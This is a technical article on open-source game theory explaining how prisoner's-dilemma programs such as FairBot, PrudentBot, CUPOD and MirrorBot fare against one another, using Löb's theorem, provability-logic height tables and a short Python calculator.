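EBot's cooperation with its copy depends on the MirrorBot probe. EBot first runs the copy against DefectBot, and the copy defects, so EBot continues. It then runs the copy against CooperateBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the copy defects. If EBot had only these two probes, it would defect against its copy. But it then runs the copy against MirrorBot. MirrorBot defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot, so the copy cooperates with MirrorBot, and EBot cooperates with the copy.

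Against TitForTatBot, EBot gets a payoff of 0. EBot cooperates because TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot, as EBot's tests require. TitForTatBot tests how EBot treats CooperateBot, finds that EBot defects, and therefore defects against EBot.

OBot exploits the other three programs. It passes their tests by cooperating with CooperateBot and defecting against DefectBot, so they cooperate with it. But OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot, and none of the four does. DBot is the only one that cooperates with DefectBot, and it defects against CooperateBot.

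These results show a weakness that the grounded simulator doesn't have. TitForTatBot rewards its opponent for cooperating with CooperateBot rather than with TitForTatBot itself. Two TitForTatBots get 3 each, but a player who switches to OBot gets 4, so the pair is not an equilibrium. Two EBots aren't in equilibrium either, because a player who switches to TitForTatBot gets 4.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program built to beat TitForTatBot's rule. The program runs its opponent with an empty input in place of a program. CooperateBot ignores its input and returns C, so the program cooperates with it. TitForTatBot tries to run the empty input, which causes an error, so the program defects. The program therefore cooperates in TitForTatBot's test, which runs it against CooperateBot, but defects in the real match. According to the post, an opponent can always recognise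 a test against a program that ignores its input.

The post also tries replacing the test with an inspection of the opponent's code. The inspector finds each instruction that would simulate the inspector's move, replaces it with the answer C, and checks whether the resulting code can still defect. A grounded simulator passes, since both of its branches now return C. But the inspector and its own copy defect against each other, because neither contains an instruction that simulates its opponent's move, so there is nothing to replace.

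### Probe simulators against MirrorBot and the grounded simulator

Duclaux and colleagues don't include MirrorBot or the grounded simulator as players, so the results in the table below are calculated from the definitions, with ε = 0.1 and independent random numbers for each player's program.

| Probe simulator | Outcome against MirrorBot | Probe simulator cooperates with grounded simulator | Grounded simulator cooperates | Both cooperate |
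|---|---|---|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | (C,C) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| EBot | (C,C) | 90% | 91% | 81.9% |
| DBot | (C,C) | 90% | 91% | 81.9% |
| OBot | (D,D) | 10% | 19% | 1.9% |

MirrorBot halts against all four because none of them runs it against another MirrorBot. EBot's last line would do this, but EBot never reaches it because MirrorBot passes the earlier test with CooperateBot. If EBot used the MirrorBot probe first, the match would never end.

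TitForTatBot and the grounded simulator always cooperate with each other. The grounded simulator cooperates with CooperateBot whether or not it draws a number below ε, so it always passes TitForTatBot's test, and TitForTatBot cooperates. When the grounded simulator runs TitForTatBot, the result is therefore cooperation, which the grounded simulator copies.

EBot's first test is less reliable because it runs the grounded simulator against DefectBot, and the grounded simulator cooperates outright 10% of the time. When that happens, EBot defects, as it would against CooperateBot. The other 90% of the time, the grounded simulator copies DefectBot's defection and passes. It also passes the test with CooperateBot, so EBot cooperates with probability 0.9.

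In the real match, the grounded simulator cooperates outright with probability 0.1. Otherwise it runs EBot, which performs its tests with new random numbers and cooperates with probability 0.9. The grounded simulator's overall probability of cooperating is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. Because the two programs' random numbers are independent, both cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.819.

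| Outcome, with EBot's action first | Probability | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| (C,C) | 81.9% | 3, 3 |
| (C,D) | 8.1% | 0, 4 |
| (D,C) | 9.1% | 4, 0 |
| (D,D) | 0.9% | 1, 1 |

EBot averages 2.83 and the grounded simulator 2.79. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the probability of mutual cooperation to about 98%. It doesn't lengthen the chain here, because EBot's tests end soon whatever ε is.

A small change to EBot would have a similar effect. It could run the opponent against DefectBot ten times with independent random numbers and defect only if the opponent cooperated every time. CooperateBot would still fail this test, but a grounded simulator with ε = 0.1 would fail it only once in ten billion matches.

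## Two FairBots written by different people

Suppose Alice and Bob each write a FairBot independently. Alice's program cooperates if it finds a proof that Bob's program cooperates with it, and Bob's program applies the same test to Alice's. The programs' texts differ, so comparing them wouldn't help. Unlike the grounded simulator, neither program has a line that sometimes cooperates outright. Each proof search seems to need the other to succeed first, which suggests that both searches fail and both programs defect.

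Most computer scientists expect this result too. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 graduate students and faculty what FairBot does against its own copy. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect. Their most common reason was that a proof of cooperation would have to show that one program proves that the other proves that the first proves, and so on forever, which could not fit within a finite budget.

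Two FairBots cooperate if their budgets are large enough. MirrorBot can get caught in an endless chain because it has to run its opponent, but FairBot only searches for a proof. A proof about a program doesn't have to follow the program's execution step by step, just as a proof that any two odd numbers have an even sum doesn't have to add up every pair.

### Löb's theorem

In the forum post *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), Slepnev introduced the problem with a program that has no opponent. It checks every proof up to some enormous length, and returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and 0 otherwise. Both answers look consistent. If there is a proof, the program returns 1, as proved. If there is none, the program returns 0, so the statement that it returns 1 is false and we would expect it to have no proof. Slepnev argued that the answer is 1, but warned readers that he had studied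 the subject for only four days.

The argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves the statement "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true". Löb's theorem states that Peano Arithmetic then also proves *P* itself. In symbols, PA ⊢ *X* means that Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves *X*, □*X* is the formula of arithmetic stating that PA has a proof of *X*, and → means "if … then":

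If PA ⊢ □*P* → *P*, then PA ⊢ *P*.

Since PA is sound, □*P* → *P* is true for every *P*, but according to the theorem, PA proves it only when it can also prove *P*. For example, if *P* is "0 = 1", then □*P* → *P* means that PA never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, it could also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

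In Slepnev's puzzle, *P* is the statement "the program returns 1". The code is enough to prove that if a proof of *P* exists within the program's limit, the program returns 1. By Löb's theorem, *P* is then provable, so with a high enough limit the program finds a proof and returns 1.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself. It states: "if PA proves this sentence, then *P*". The diagonal lemma, which also lets FairBot refer to its own code, guarantees that such a sentence exists. The argument then runs as follows:

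1. Suppose PA proves Ψ. A computer can check that proof, and PA can reproduce the check, so PA also proves that Ψ is provable.
2. Ψ states that if Ψ is provable, then *P*. Combining this with step 1, PA proves *P*.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves □Ψ → □*P*.
4. By assumption, PA proves □*P* → *P*. It therefore proves □Ψ → *P*.
5. This is exactly what Ψ states, so PA has now proved Ψ without assuming it.
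6. By the reasoning in step 1, PA also proves □Ψ. Together with step 4, this gives *P*.

Critch and colleagues find the proof somewhat unsatisfying because Ψ has little to do with the programs. They conjecture that there is a more direct proof, which begins with the statement that it is a proof of *P*. They also imagine an institutional equivalent, in which two organisations each have a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will. The organisations inspect each other's rules and sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. The document imposes no penalties, but each organisation can read it, conclude that the other will cooperate, and follow its own policy.

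### The proof for Alice and Bob

Let *A* be the statement "Alice's program cooperates with Bob's" and *B* the statement "Bob's program cooperates with Alice's". PA can prove each line below.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □*B* → *A*, and □*A* → *B* | This is how the two FairBots work |
| 2 | (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*) | Combine the two halves of line 1 |
| 3 | □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*) | A proof of two things together gives a proof of each |
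| 4 | □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*) | Line 3 followed by line 2 |
| 5 | *A* and *B* | Löb's theorem applied to line 4 |

Line 5 gives a proof of *B*, which Alice's program finds, and a proof of *A*, which Bob's program finds. The outcome is (C,C).

Slepnev first proved the result in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues published the proof with his permission. They also give a shorter version for a FairBot that plays a copy of itself. In that case *A* and *B* are the same statement, so line 1 already has the form that Löb's theorem requires. They prefer the longer version because it doesn't depend on the two programs being the same.

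The pair is also in equilibrium. Bob's FairBot is unexploitable, so Alice can't get 4 by switching, and she already gets 3.

The five lines put no limit on the length of proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which extends the result to FairBots with large budgets.

The result also holds when the programs act partly at random. Critch and colleagues describe a FairBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability *q*. Otherwise it defects. For large budgets and any *q* of at least 0.5, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, or at least *q*² if their random numbers are independent. At *q* = 0.9, these minimums are 80% and 81%.

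### Why the pair doesn't settle on defection

Barasz and colleagues explain that FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect, which breaks the symmetry between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Without that difference in view, mutual defection can look just as self-fulfilling, because if neither program finds a proof, both defect, and neither has missed a proof of anything true.

To prove mutual defection in the same way, PA would first have to prove "if Bob's program provably defects, then Alice's program defects". This statement is true. If PA is consistent and proves that Bob's program defects, then it has no proof that Bob's program cooperates, so Alice's search fails. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove the statement this way, and Löb's theorem can't be applied. The corresponding statement about cooperation doesn't depend on PA's consistency, because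 FairBot cooperates as soon as it finds a proof.

Readers of Slepnev's 2010 post ran into the same difficulty. His program cooperates if it proves that it and its opponent will make the same move. One reader considered a match against a "Defection Rock", which always defects. The program must defect too, because if it cooperated, it would have proved something false. The reader objected that the program could find this argument, conclude that both players make the same move because both defect, and therefore cooperate. Slepnev replied that the argument relies on the program's proof checker being correct. People reasoning about the program can assume this, but the program can't prove it.

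CUPOD needs a proof to defect instead of to cooperate, and two copies of it with large budgets defect against each other.

### What Alice and Bob can do differently

Only line 1 of the proof depends on the programs' code, and it requires only that PA can prove how each program responds to a proof. Alice and Bob can therefore use different programming languages, coding schemes, variable names and comments. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that a FairBot written in BASIC would cooperate with one written in recursion theory, whereas Howard's and McAfee's clique programs would not cooperate across languages.

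*Loebian cooperation version 2* turns this into two conditions for belonging to a family of cooperators. First, a program in the family must never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Second, a formal theory must prove, within a set number of symbols, that the program cooperates whenever a proof shorter than some larger limit shows that it and its opponent make the same move. Any two programs in the family cooperate with each other and are in equilibrium. The family includes different implementations of one algorithm, programs with slightly higher search limits and programs that use stronger theories.

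Barasz and colleagues show that Alice's and Bob's programs still cooperate when they use different formal systems, if the two systems share a suitable core. Löb's theorem must hold for the core, both systems must prove everything the core proves, and the core must be able to prove the first four lines of the argument. Löb's theorem then guarantees that the core contains a proof of mutual cooperation. This is also a proof in Alice's system and in Bob's, so both programs find a proof that the other cooperates.

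The two systems can even contradict each other. If Alice's program uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" and Bob's uses PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", the programs still cooperate, because PA is a suitable core.

However, Bob's choice is unwise because his extra axiom is false, which makes his system unsound. Consider an opponent that cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA of 0 = 1. It never finds one, so it always defects. But Bob's system proves that such a proof exists, and hence that the opponent cooperates. With no limit on proof length, Bob's program would cooperate and get a payoff of 0.

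### CIMCIC and other versions of the test

Alice and Bob might also choose different tests. CIMCIC, for example, cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Critch and colleagues prove that, with large budgets, CIMCIC cooperates with both its copy and FairBot, even though its test seems even more likely than FairBot's to leave two copies stuck.

The same five lines explain why. An implication is true whenever its "then" part is true, so a proof that the opponent cooperates needs only a short addition to prove the implication CIMCIC is looking for. CIMCIC therefore cooperates if its opponent's cooperation is provable, which is all that line 1 requires. The other lines stay the same.

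With no limit on proof length, CIMCIC's test is equivalent to FairBot's, even though the implication CIMCIC must prove is a weaker claim than the opponent's cooperation. Suppose CIMCIC finds a proof of its implication. PA can prove that this proof exists, and therefore that CIMCIC cooperates. Combined with the implication, this proves that the opponent cooperates, which is what FairBot's test requires. This second proof is longer, so it might not fit if proof length is limited.

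The forum post *Is there only one FairBot* finds the same equivalence for two other tests: Slepnev's original, which looks for a proof that both programs make the same move, and James Payor's, which looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates if the program's own cooperation is provable. The post raises the question of whether every unexploitable program of this simple type that cooperates with itself is equivalent to FairBot. A reply gives a counterexample, a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves the opponent's cooperation. This program is unexploitable and cooperates with its copy, but its test isn't equivalent to FairBot's.

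### The height table

For many proof searchers, a short calculation gives the outcome of a pairing without a new proof. It applies to what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent decides entirely by whether certain statements are provable. These statements may concern only the agent's own action and how the opponent acts against the agent and against simpler modal agents. CIMCIC qualifies because the statements may mention the agent's own action. CooperateBot and DefectBot also count, although they ignore what is provable.

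To use the method, we write each program's rule as a formula. As before, *A* means that the first program cooperates, and *B* means that the second does.

| Program | Rule if it plays first | Rule if it plays second |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | *A* = □*B* | *B* = □*A* |
| CIMCIC | *A* = □(*A* → *B*) | *B* = □(*B* → *A*) |
| DefectBot | *A* = false | *B* = false |

We then fill in a table row by row, starting at height 0. At each height, □*X* counts as true if *X* was true at every lower height. There are no heights below 0, so every boxed statement counts as true at height 0. The outcome is the pair of actions the columns settle on.

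When two FairBots play each other, both boxed statements are true at height 0, so both programs cooperate. This makes both boxed statements true at height 1, and by the same reasoning both programs cooperate at every height.

| Height | □*B* | □*A* | Alice's FairBot | Bob's FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | true | true | C | C |

Against DefectBot, FairBot starts with C because □*B* counts as true at height 0. But DefectBot defects at height 0, so □*B* is false from height 1 onwards, and the outcome is (D,D).

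| Height | □*B* | FairBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | D | D |
| 2 | false | D | D |

FairBot and CIMCIC settle immediately on (C,C), as do two CIMCICs.

| Height | □*B* | □(*B* → *A*) | FairBot | CIMCIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | true | true | C | C |

A boxed statement can change from true to false as the height increases, but it can't change back, because the lower height at which the statement inside the box failed still counts. There are finitely many boxed statements, so the table must eventually stop changing. Once all the boxed columns have the same values in two successive rows, every later row is the same.

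### What the heights mean

Height 0 describes what would happen if PA were inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot plays C against DefectBot at height 0, though it never does so in reality. At height 1, PA is consistent, but adding the axiom "PA is consistent" makes it inconsistent. Each further height allows one more such axiom before the theory becomes inconsistent. Since PA is sound, it stays consistent however many of these axioms are added, so the real outcome is the one that holds at all sufficiently large heights.

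Arbital's online reference article *Modal combat* reaches the same result for FairBot and DefectBot by algebra. Substituting DefectBot's rule into FairBot's shows that FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction, which it does not.

The table also shows what PA can prove, since PA proves exactly the statements that hold at every height. Two FairBots cooperate from height 0 onwards, so PA proves that they cooperate. FairBot defects against DefectBot only from height 1 onwards, so PA can't prove that it defects, though PA with the axiom "PA is consistent" can. PrudentBot depends on this difference because it needs a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

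The method comes from provability logic, in which □ means "is provable". According to the encyclopedia article *Provability Logic*, Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that this logic captures everything PA can prove about its own provability that can be written in its notation. The forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares the method to using a truth table instead of a proof in ordinary logic.

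### Two matches that take longer to settle

CIMCIC's match against DefectBot shows why a boxed statement must have held at every lower height and not only at the previous one.

| Height | □(*A* → *B*) | CIMCIC | DefectBot | *A* → *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | C | D | false |
| 1 | false | D | D | true |
| 2 | false | D | D | true |

CIMCIC's defection makes the implication true but unprovable, as in its match against a clique program. In the table, the implication is false at height 0 and true from height 1 onwards. The failure at height 0 makes its boxed version false at every later height, so CIMCIC keeps defecting.

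The next opponent is a contrary program that defects if it proves that FairBot cooperates with it, and otherwise cooperates. Its rule is *B* = not □*A*.

| Height | □*B* | □*A* | FairBot | Contrary program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | true | D | D |
| 2 | false | false | D | C |
| 3 | false | false | D | C |

The outcome is (D,C), so FairBot gets 4 and the contrary program gets 0. The contrary program cooperates, but only from height 2 onwards, so PA can't prove that it cooperates, and FairBot defects. Arbital derives an equivalent formula for the contrary program's cooperation and mistakenly labels it false, but correctly concludes that FairBot defects.

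### Programs outside the method

No formula of this kind can describe a clique program. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent must treat two opponents alike if PA proves that they give the same output on every input. A clique program cooperates with its exact copy but not with an equivalent program that is written differently.

In any particular match, however, the clique program's action is fixed and easy to prove. It defects against any program whose text differs from its own, so its column contains D at every height. The table for FairBot against DefectBot therefore also gives the outcome for FairBot against a clique program, and the same is true for CIMCIC.

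The method doesn't apply to two MirrorBots either, but for a different reason. MirrorBot doesn't look for a proof, so its rule has no box, and the table doesn't determine whether the outcome is (C,C) or (D,D).

### Automating the calculation

A few lines of Python can fill in the table for the rules above. `True` stands for cooperation, and `box` checks whether a statement held at every lower height.

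```
def play(first, second, rows=10):
    past = []
    for height in range(rows):
        box = lambda claim: all(claim(a, b) for a, b in past)
        past.append((first(box), second(box)))
    return past[-1]

fairbot_first  = lambda box: box(lambda a, b: b)
fairbot_second = lambda box: box(lambda a, b: a)
cimcic_second  = lambda box: box(lambda a, b: (not b) or a)
defect_second  = lambda box: False

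print(play(fairbot_first, fairbot_second))   # (True, True)
print(play(fairbot_first, cimcic_second))    # (True, True)
print(play(fairbot_first, defect_second))    # (False, False)
```

If a program also tests its opponents against simpler agents, the calculation needs extra columns for those matches. Two members of the group behind Barasz and colleagues' paper wrote a Haskell program, `provability`, that handles these cases, and the group used it to check their results. Critch and colleagues describe it as efficient enough for tournaments between dozens of programs. Sevilla wrote another version, *Modal Logic in the Wolfram Language*, but calls it "hugely inefficient".

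The Haskell program assumes that proof searches have no length limit, so it can't calculate how large a budget Alice and Bob need.

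## Proof searchers with stricter or reversed tests

FairBot and CIMCIC cooperate with each other because each needs only a proof that its opponent cooperates. Other proof searchers require more than that, or search for a proof of defection instead. Some of these still cooperate with FairBot, but others defect against copies of themselves or lose to FairBot.

### The case for defecting against CooperateBot

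Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get 4 against CooperateBot, where FairBot gets 3. They expect some readers to see FairBot's cooperation with a trusting opponent as a virtue, and reply with a deliberately silly example. Suppose you have a cold and are deciding whether to go out, which would infect your friends. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and make you ill enough to go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting an outbreak. Cold viruses hardly ever do this. The payoffs make this a prisoner's dilemma against CooperateBot, in which cooperating means going out and spreading the virus, and few people would feel they owed the virus that.

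Barasz and colleagues point out that the example has limits. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, bargaining with it might make sense. If you cared about the virus as much as about your friends, the payoffs would no longer form a prisoner's dilemma. But in the game as defined, the payoffs already include everything the players care about, so 4 is better than 3.

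Critch and colleagues add a reason that concerns populations. Programs that exploit CooperateBot could drive it out, which would make it harder for DefectBot to survive.

### PrudentBot's two conditions

PrudentBot keeps FairBot's test and adds a second one:

```
PrudentBot (opponent):
    if PA proves run(opponent, me) = C
    and PA+1 proves run(opponent, DefectBot) = D:
        return C
    return D
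```

PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic with the extra axiom "PA is consistent". PA+2 also has the axiom "PA+1 is consistent", and so on. The first condition, which requires a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, makes PrudentBot unexploitable for the same reason that FairBot is. The second, which requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, excludes CooperateBot, because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot.

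The second condition needs the stronger system because PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot without assuming its own consistency. Oesterheld notes that, without that assumption, PA also can't prove that CIMCIC or PrudentBot defects against any opponent.

In a height table, "PA proves *X*" counts as true if *X* held at every lower height. "PA+1 proves *X*" ignores height 0, where PA is inconsistent, and requires *X* only at the lower heights from 1 upwards. Here is PrudentBot against FairBot:

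| Height | FairBot's move against DefectBot | PA proves FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot | PA+1 proves FairBot defects against DefectBot | PrudentBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | D | true | true | C | C |
| 2 | D | true | true | C | C |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only at height 0, which PA+1 ignores. Both conditions therefore hold at every height, and the outcome is (C,C).

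Now suppose PrudentBot looked for both proofs in PA:

| Height | FairBot's move against DefectBot | PA proves FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot | PA proves FairBot defects against DefectBot | Weakened PrudentBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | D | true | false | D | C |
| 2 | D | true | false | D | D |
| 3 | D | false | false | D | D |

FairBot now fails the test because it cooperates with DefectBot at height 0, so the weakened PrudentBot defects from height 1. FairBot then has no proof that its opponent cooperates, so it defects from height 2. The outcome is (D,D), even though FairBot actually defects against DefectBot.

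The ordinary PrudentBot also cooperates with a copy of itself. Against DefectBot, the copy plays C at height 0 and D afterwards, as FairBot does, so the first of these two tables applies with the copy in FairBot's place.

Against CooperateBot, both conditions hold at heights 0 and 1. At height 2 the second condition fails, because CooperateBot cooperated with DefectBot at height 1. PrudentBot defects from then on, so the outcome is (D,C), with payoffs of 4 and 0. Because PrudentBot doesn't switch to defection until height 2, PA+2 can prove that it defects but PA+1 can't, which agrees with Barasz and colleagues' result.

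### How strong the second system should be

LaVictoire and colleagues warn that PrudentBot cooperates with its copy only if its second condition uses a stronger system than its first. Under the height rules, if both conditions used PA+1, PrudentBot would cooperate with DefectBot at heights 0 and 1 and defect from height 2. Because PA+1 checks height 1, each copy would fail the other's second test.

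The second system can be more than one step stronger. Barasz and colleagues note that a much stronger one lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs at no extra risk, since the first condition still protects it. For example, a FairBot that looks for its proofs in PA+1 also cooperates with DefectBot at heights 0 and 1, so the ordinary PrudentBot defects against it and the outcome is (D,D). If PrudentBot used PA+2 for its second condition, it would ignore both heights, and the outcome would be (C,C). Both results follow from the definitions.

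### PrudentBot against CIMCIC

Oesterheld proved that PrudentBot and CIMCIC cooperate. Let *A* be "CIMCIC cooperates with PrudentBot" and *B* be "PrudentBot cooperates with CIMCIC".

1. PA+1 proves that CIMCIC defects against DefectBot. PA can check this proof, so PA proves that PrudentBot's second condition holds.
2. Only PrudentBot's first condition remains, so PA proves □*A* → *B*.
3. CIMCIC cooperates if PrudentBot's cooperation is provable, so PA proves □*B* → *A*.
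4. If *A* is provable, PA can also prove that it is provable. By step 2, *B* is then provable, and by step 3, *A* is true. PA therefore proves □*A* → *A*.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *A*.

Both of PrudentBot's conditions now hold, so it cooperates. CIMCIC also cooperates because *A* is true. The pair is in equilibrium because neither program is exploitable and each player already gets 3.

### No shortcut without an outside test

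PrudentBot has to examine a match it doesn't play in, between its opponent and DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that no better formula can avoid this. If a modal agent considers only its own match, and it and FairBot cooperate with each other, it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

To see why, call the agent *X*. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that *X* cooperates with it. PA can check that proof, so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with *X*. PA proves the same about CooperateBot, because it cooperates with everyone. *X*'s decision depends only on what PA can prove about *X*'s own match, so *X* must make the same choice against both opponents. The theorem also covers CIMCIC, because any rule that mentions the program's own action has an equivalent that doesn't.

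A program with a list of approved texts can avoid the outside test, but it cooperates only with the exact FairBots on its list.

### Opponents that do better by FairBot

PrudentBot does worse than FairBot against at least one opponent, so Arbital's conclusion that PrudentBot dominates FairBot is too strong. That opponent cooperates if it proves that the program it is playing cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot passes this test and gets 3. PrudentBot fails it because it defects against CooperateBot, and the match ends in mutual defection. This follows from the height rules.

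The general problem, according to Barasz and colleagues, is that if two modal agents ever act differently against some modal agent, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Their example, TrollBot, cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 3 from TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot each get 1. They doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice. They expect most programs either to ignore their opponent or to respond to predictions of what it will do, and they consider PrudentBot good enough against both kinds. They leave open how to make that judgement precise.

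### Two CUPODs

CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only after proving that its opponent defects. Soundness guarantees that the opponent really does, so CUPOD never exploits anyone. With large budgets, two CUPODs defect against each other. Critch and colleagues report that many readers expect CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily than FairBot, because FairBot, though never exploited, may exploit others.

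Löb's theorem applies as it does to two FairBots, except that the self-fulfilling statement is now that both programs defect. The height table settles at once:

| Height | PA proves Bob's CUPOD defects | PA proves Alice's CUPOD defects | Alice's CUPOD | Bob's CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | D | D |
| 1 | true | true | D | D |

Two CUPODs would score higher with a smaller proof budget. If each could read only ten symbols of proof, neither would find a proof that the other defects, so both would cooperate by default and get 3 instead of the 1 they get with large budgets. However, DefectBot would exploit the ten-symbol version.

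Critch and colleagues apply this to institutions. Two organisations may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then open their rules to inspection, each may come to expect the other to defect, and so defect itself. Critch and colleagues suggest that an organisation about to reveal its inner workings should first switch from CUPOD's rule to FairBot's.

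### FairBot against CUPOD

When CUPOD plays FairBot, CUPOD defects if it proves that FairBot defects, and FairBot cooperates if it proves that CUPOD cooperates. Neither search directly helps the other succeed, so there is no self-fulfilling statement to which Löb's theorem could apply.

With no limit on proof length, the height table gives the answer:

| Height | PA proves CUPOD cooperates | PA proves FairBot defects | FairBot | CUPOD |
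|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | false | D | C |
| 2 | false | false | D | C |

FairBot defects against CUPOD because PA can't prove that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD cooperates because PA can't prove that FairBot defects. FairBot therefore gets 4 and CUPOD gets 0.

For programs with a proof budget, the question stayed open for four years. In 2022 Critch and colleagues conjectured (D,C) for large budgets and described an argument for it that they said had a gap. The argument treats FairBot and CUPOD as mirror images, so one should cooperate while the other defects, and FairBot must be the one that defects because it is unexploitable. The mirror image is imperfect because exchanging C and D in the two programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker that both use. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (September 2026) still mentioned pairings from the 2022 paper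 whose outcomes were "conjectured but unproved".

Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap in November 2026 by choosing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It has one symbol for C and one for D, and its only axiom about them is that one stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The argument then has five steps.

1. **Exchange the symbols in a proof.** Take any valid proof and swap the symbols for C and D throughout. The rules of logic don't depend on which symbol appears, and the axioms of PA contain neither. The axiom about the actions has a swapped version, which the system also includes as an axiom. The result is therefore a valid proof of the swapped statement. Its length is the same, because length is the number of symbols.
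2. **Exchange the actions in the programs.** Swapping C and D in FairBot's code gives a program that returns D if it proves that its opponent plays D, and otherwise returns C. This is CUPOD with the same budget. Swapping again gives FairBot back.
3. **Exchange the programs' names.** A statement normally refers to a program by a code number, which contains no action symbol. Swapping C and D in a statement about FairBot would leave that number unchanged, so the new statement would still be about FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues instead refer to each program by a calculation that starts from a number FairBot and CUPOD share and fills in the two action symbols in a given order. One order produces FairBot's code and the other produces CUPOD's. Swapping the symbols therefore turns "CUPOD cooperates with FairBot" into "FairBot defects against CUPOD".
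4. **Compare the searches.** FairBot looks for a proof of the first of these statements and CUPOD for a proof of the second. By step 1, either both have a proof within the budget or neither does. If both do, FairBot cooperates and CUPOD defects. If neither does, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. The outcome is therefore (C,D) or (D,C).
5. **Use soundness.** FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so (C,D) is impossible. The outcome is (D,C).

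The height table has the same structure. Its two proof columns agree in every row, as step 4 requires, and the programs always play opposite moves. The outcome (C,D) appears only at height 0, where PA is inconsistent and soundness does not rule it out.

The proof holds for every budget, as long as both programs have the same one. It also requires a system that writes the two actions at equal length. If C took one symbol to write and D took two, swapping them could make a proof too long for the budget, and the two searches might no longer succeed or fail together. Soundness alone would still exclude (C,D), but not (C,C) or (D,D).

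Swapping C and D also turns a match between two FairBots into a match between two CUPODs. With a large budget, the FairBots reach (C,C), so the CUPODs reach (D,D). The programs' code doesn't mention payoffs, so the logic is the same in both matches, but each FairBot gets 3 and each CUPOD gets 1.

The next table gives the outcomes with unlimited proofs. Each outcome lists the action of the program on the left first. The results for PrudentBot against CUPOD, and for CUPOD against CooperateBot and DefectBot, come from the height rules.

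| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | (C,C) | (D,D) | (C,C) | (C,C) | (D,C) |
| PrudentBot | (D,C) | (D,D) | (C,C) | (C,C) | (D,C) |
| CUPOD | (C,C) | (D,D) | (C,D) | (C,D) | (D,D) |

Two CUPODs are not in equilibrium, because a player who switches to FairBot raises their payoff from 1 to 4.

### WaitFairBot

PrudentBot could cooperate with more programs once it used a stronger system for its second test. Barasz and colleagues use a family of programs called WaitFairBot to show that no modal agent, however strong its system, can cooperate with every opponent that would cooperate in return.

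Each WaitFairBot has a delay, written *K*. It cooperates if PA+*K* is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with it. The consistency condition is true, so it never changes what WaitFairBot does. But it affects what other programs can prove, because a proof that WaitFairBot cooperates has to assume that PA+*K* is consistent.

In a height table, WaitFairBot defects at every height from 0 to *K*. At each height above *K*, it cooperates if its opponent cooperated at every height from *K* to the one just below.

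A FairBot that looks for its proofs in PA+2 ignores heights 0 and 1. The table, calculated from the definitions, shows its matches against WaitFairBots with delays of 1 and 3, with FairBot's move listed first.

| Height | Against delay 1 | Against delay 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (C,D) | (C,D) |
| 1 | (C,D) | (C,D) |
| 2 | (C,C) | (C,D) |
| 3 | (C,C) | (D,D) |
| 4 | (C,C) | (D,D) |

With a delay of 1, WaitFairBot starts cooperating at height 2, which is the first height that this FairBot checks. With a delay of 3, WaitFairBot is still defecting at height 2. This FairBot therefore defects at height 3, which is the first height that WaitFairBot checks, and the match ends in mutual defection. A FairBot that uses proofs in a stronger system could achieve mutual cooperation at a delay of 3, but would fail to at some longer delay. The ordinary FairBot, which uses PA, does not cooperate with WaitFairBot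 at any delay.

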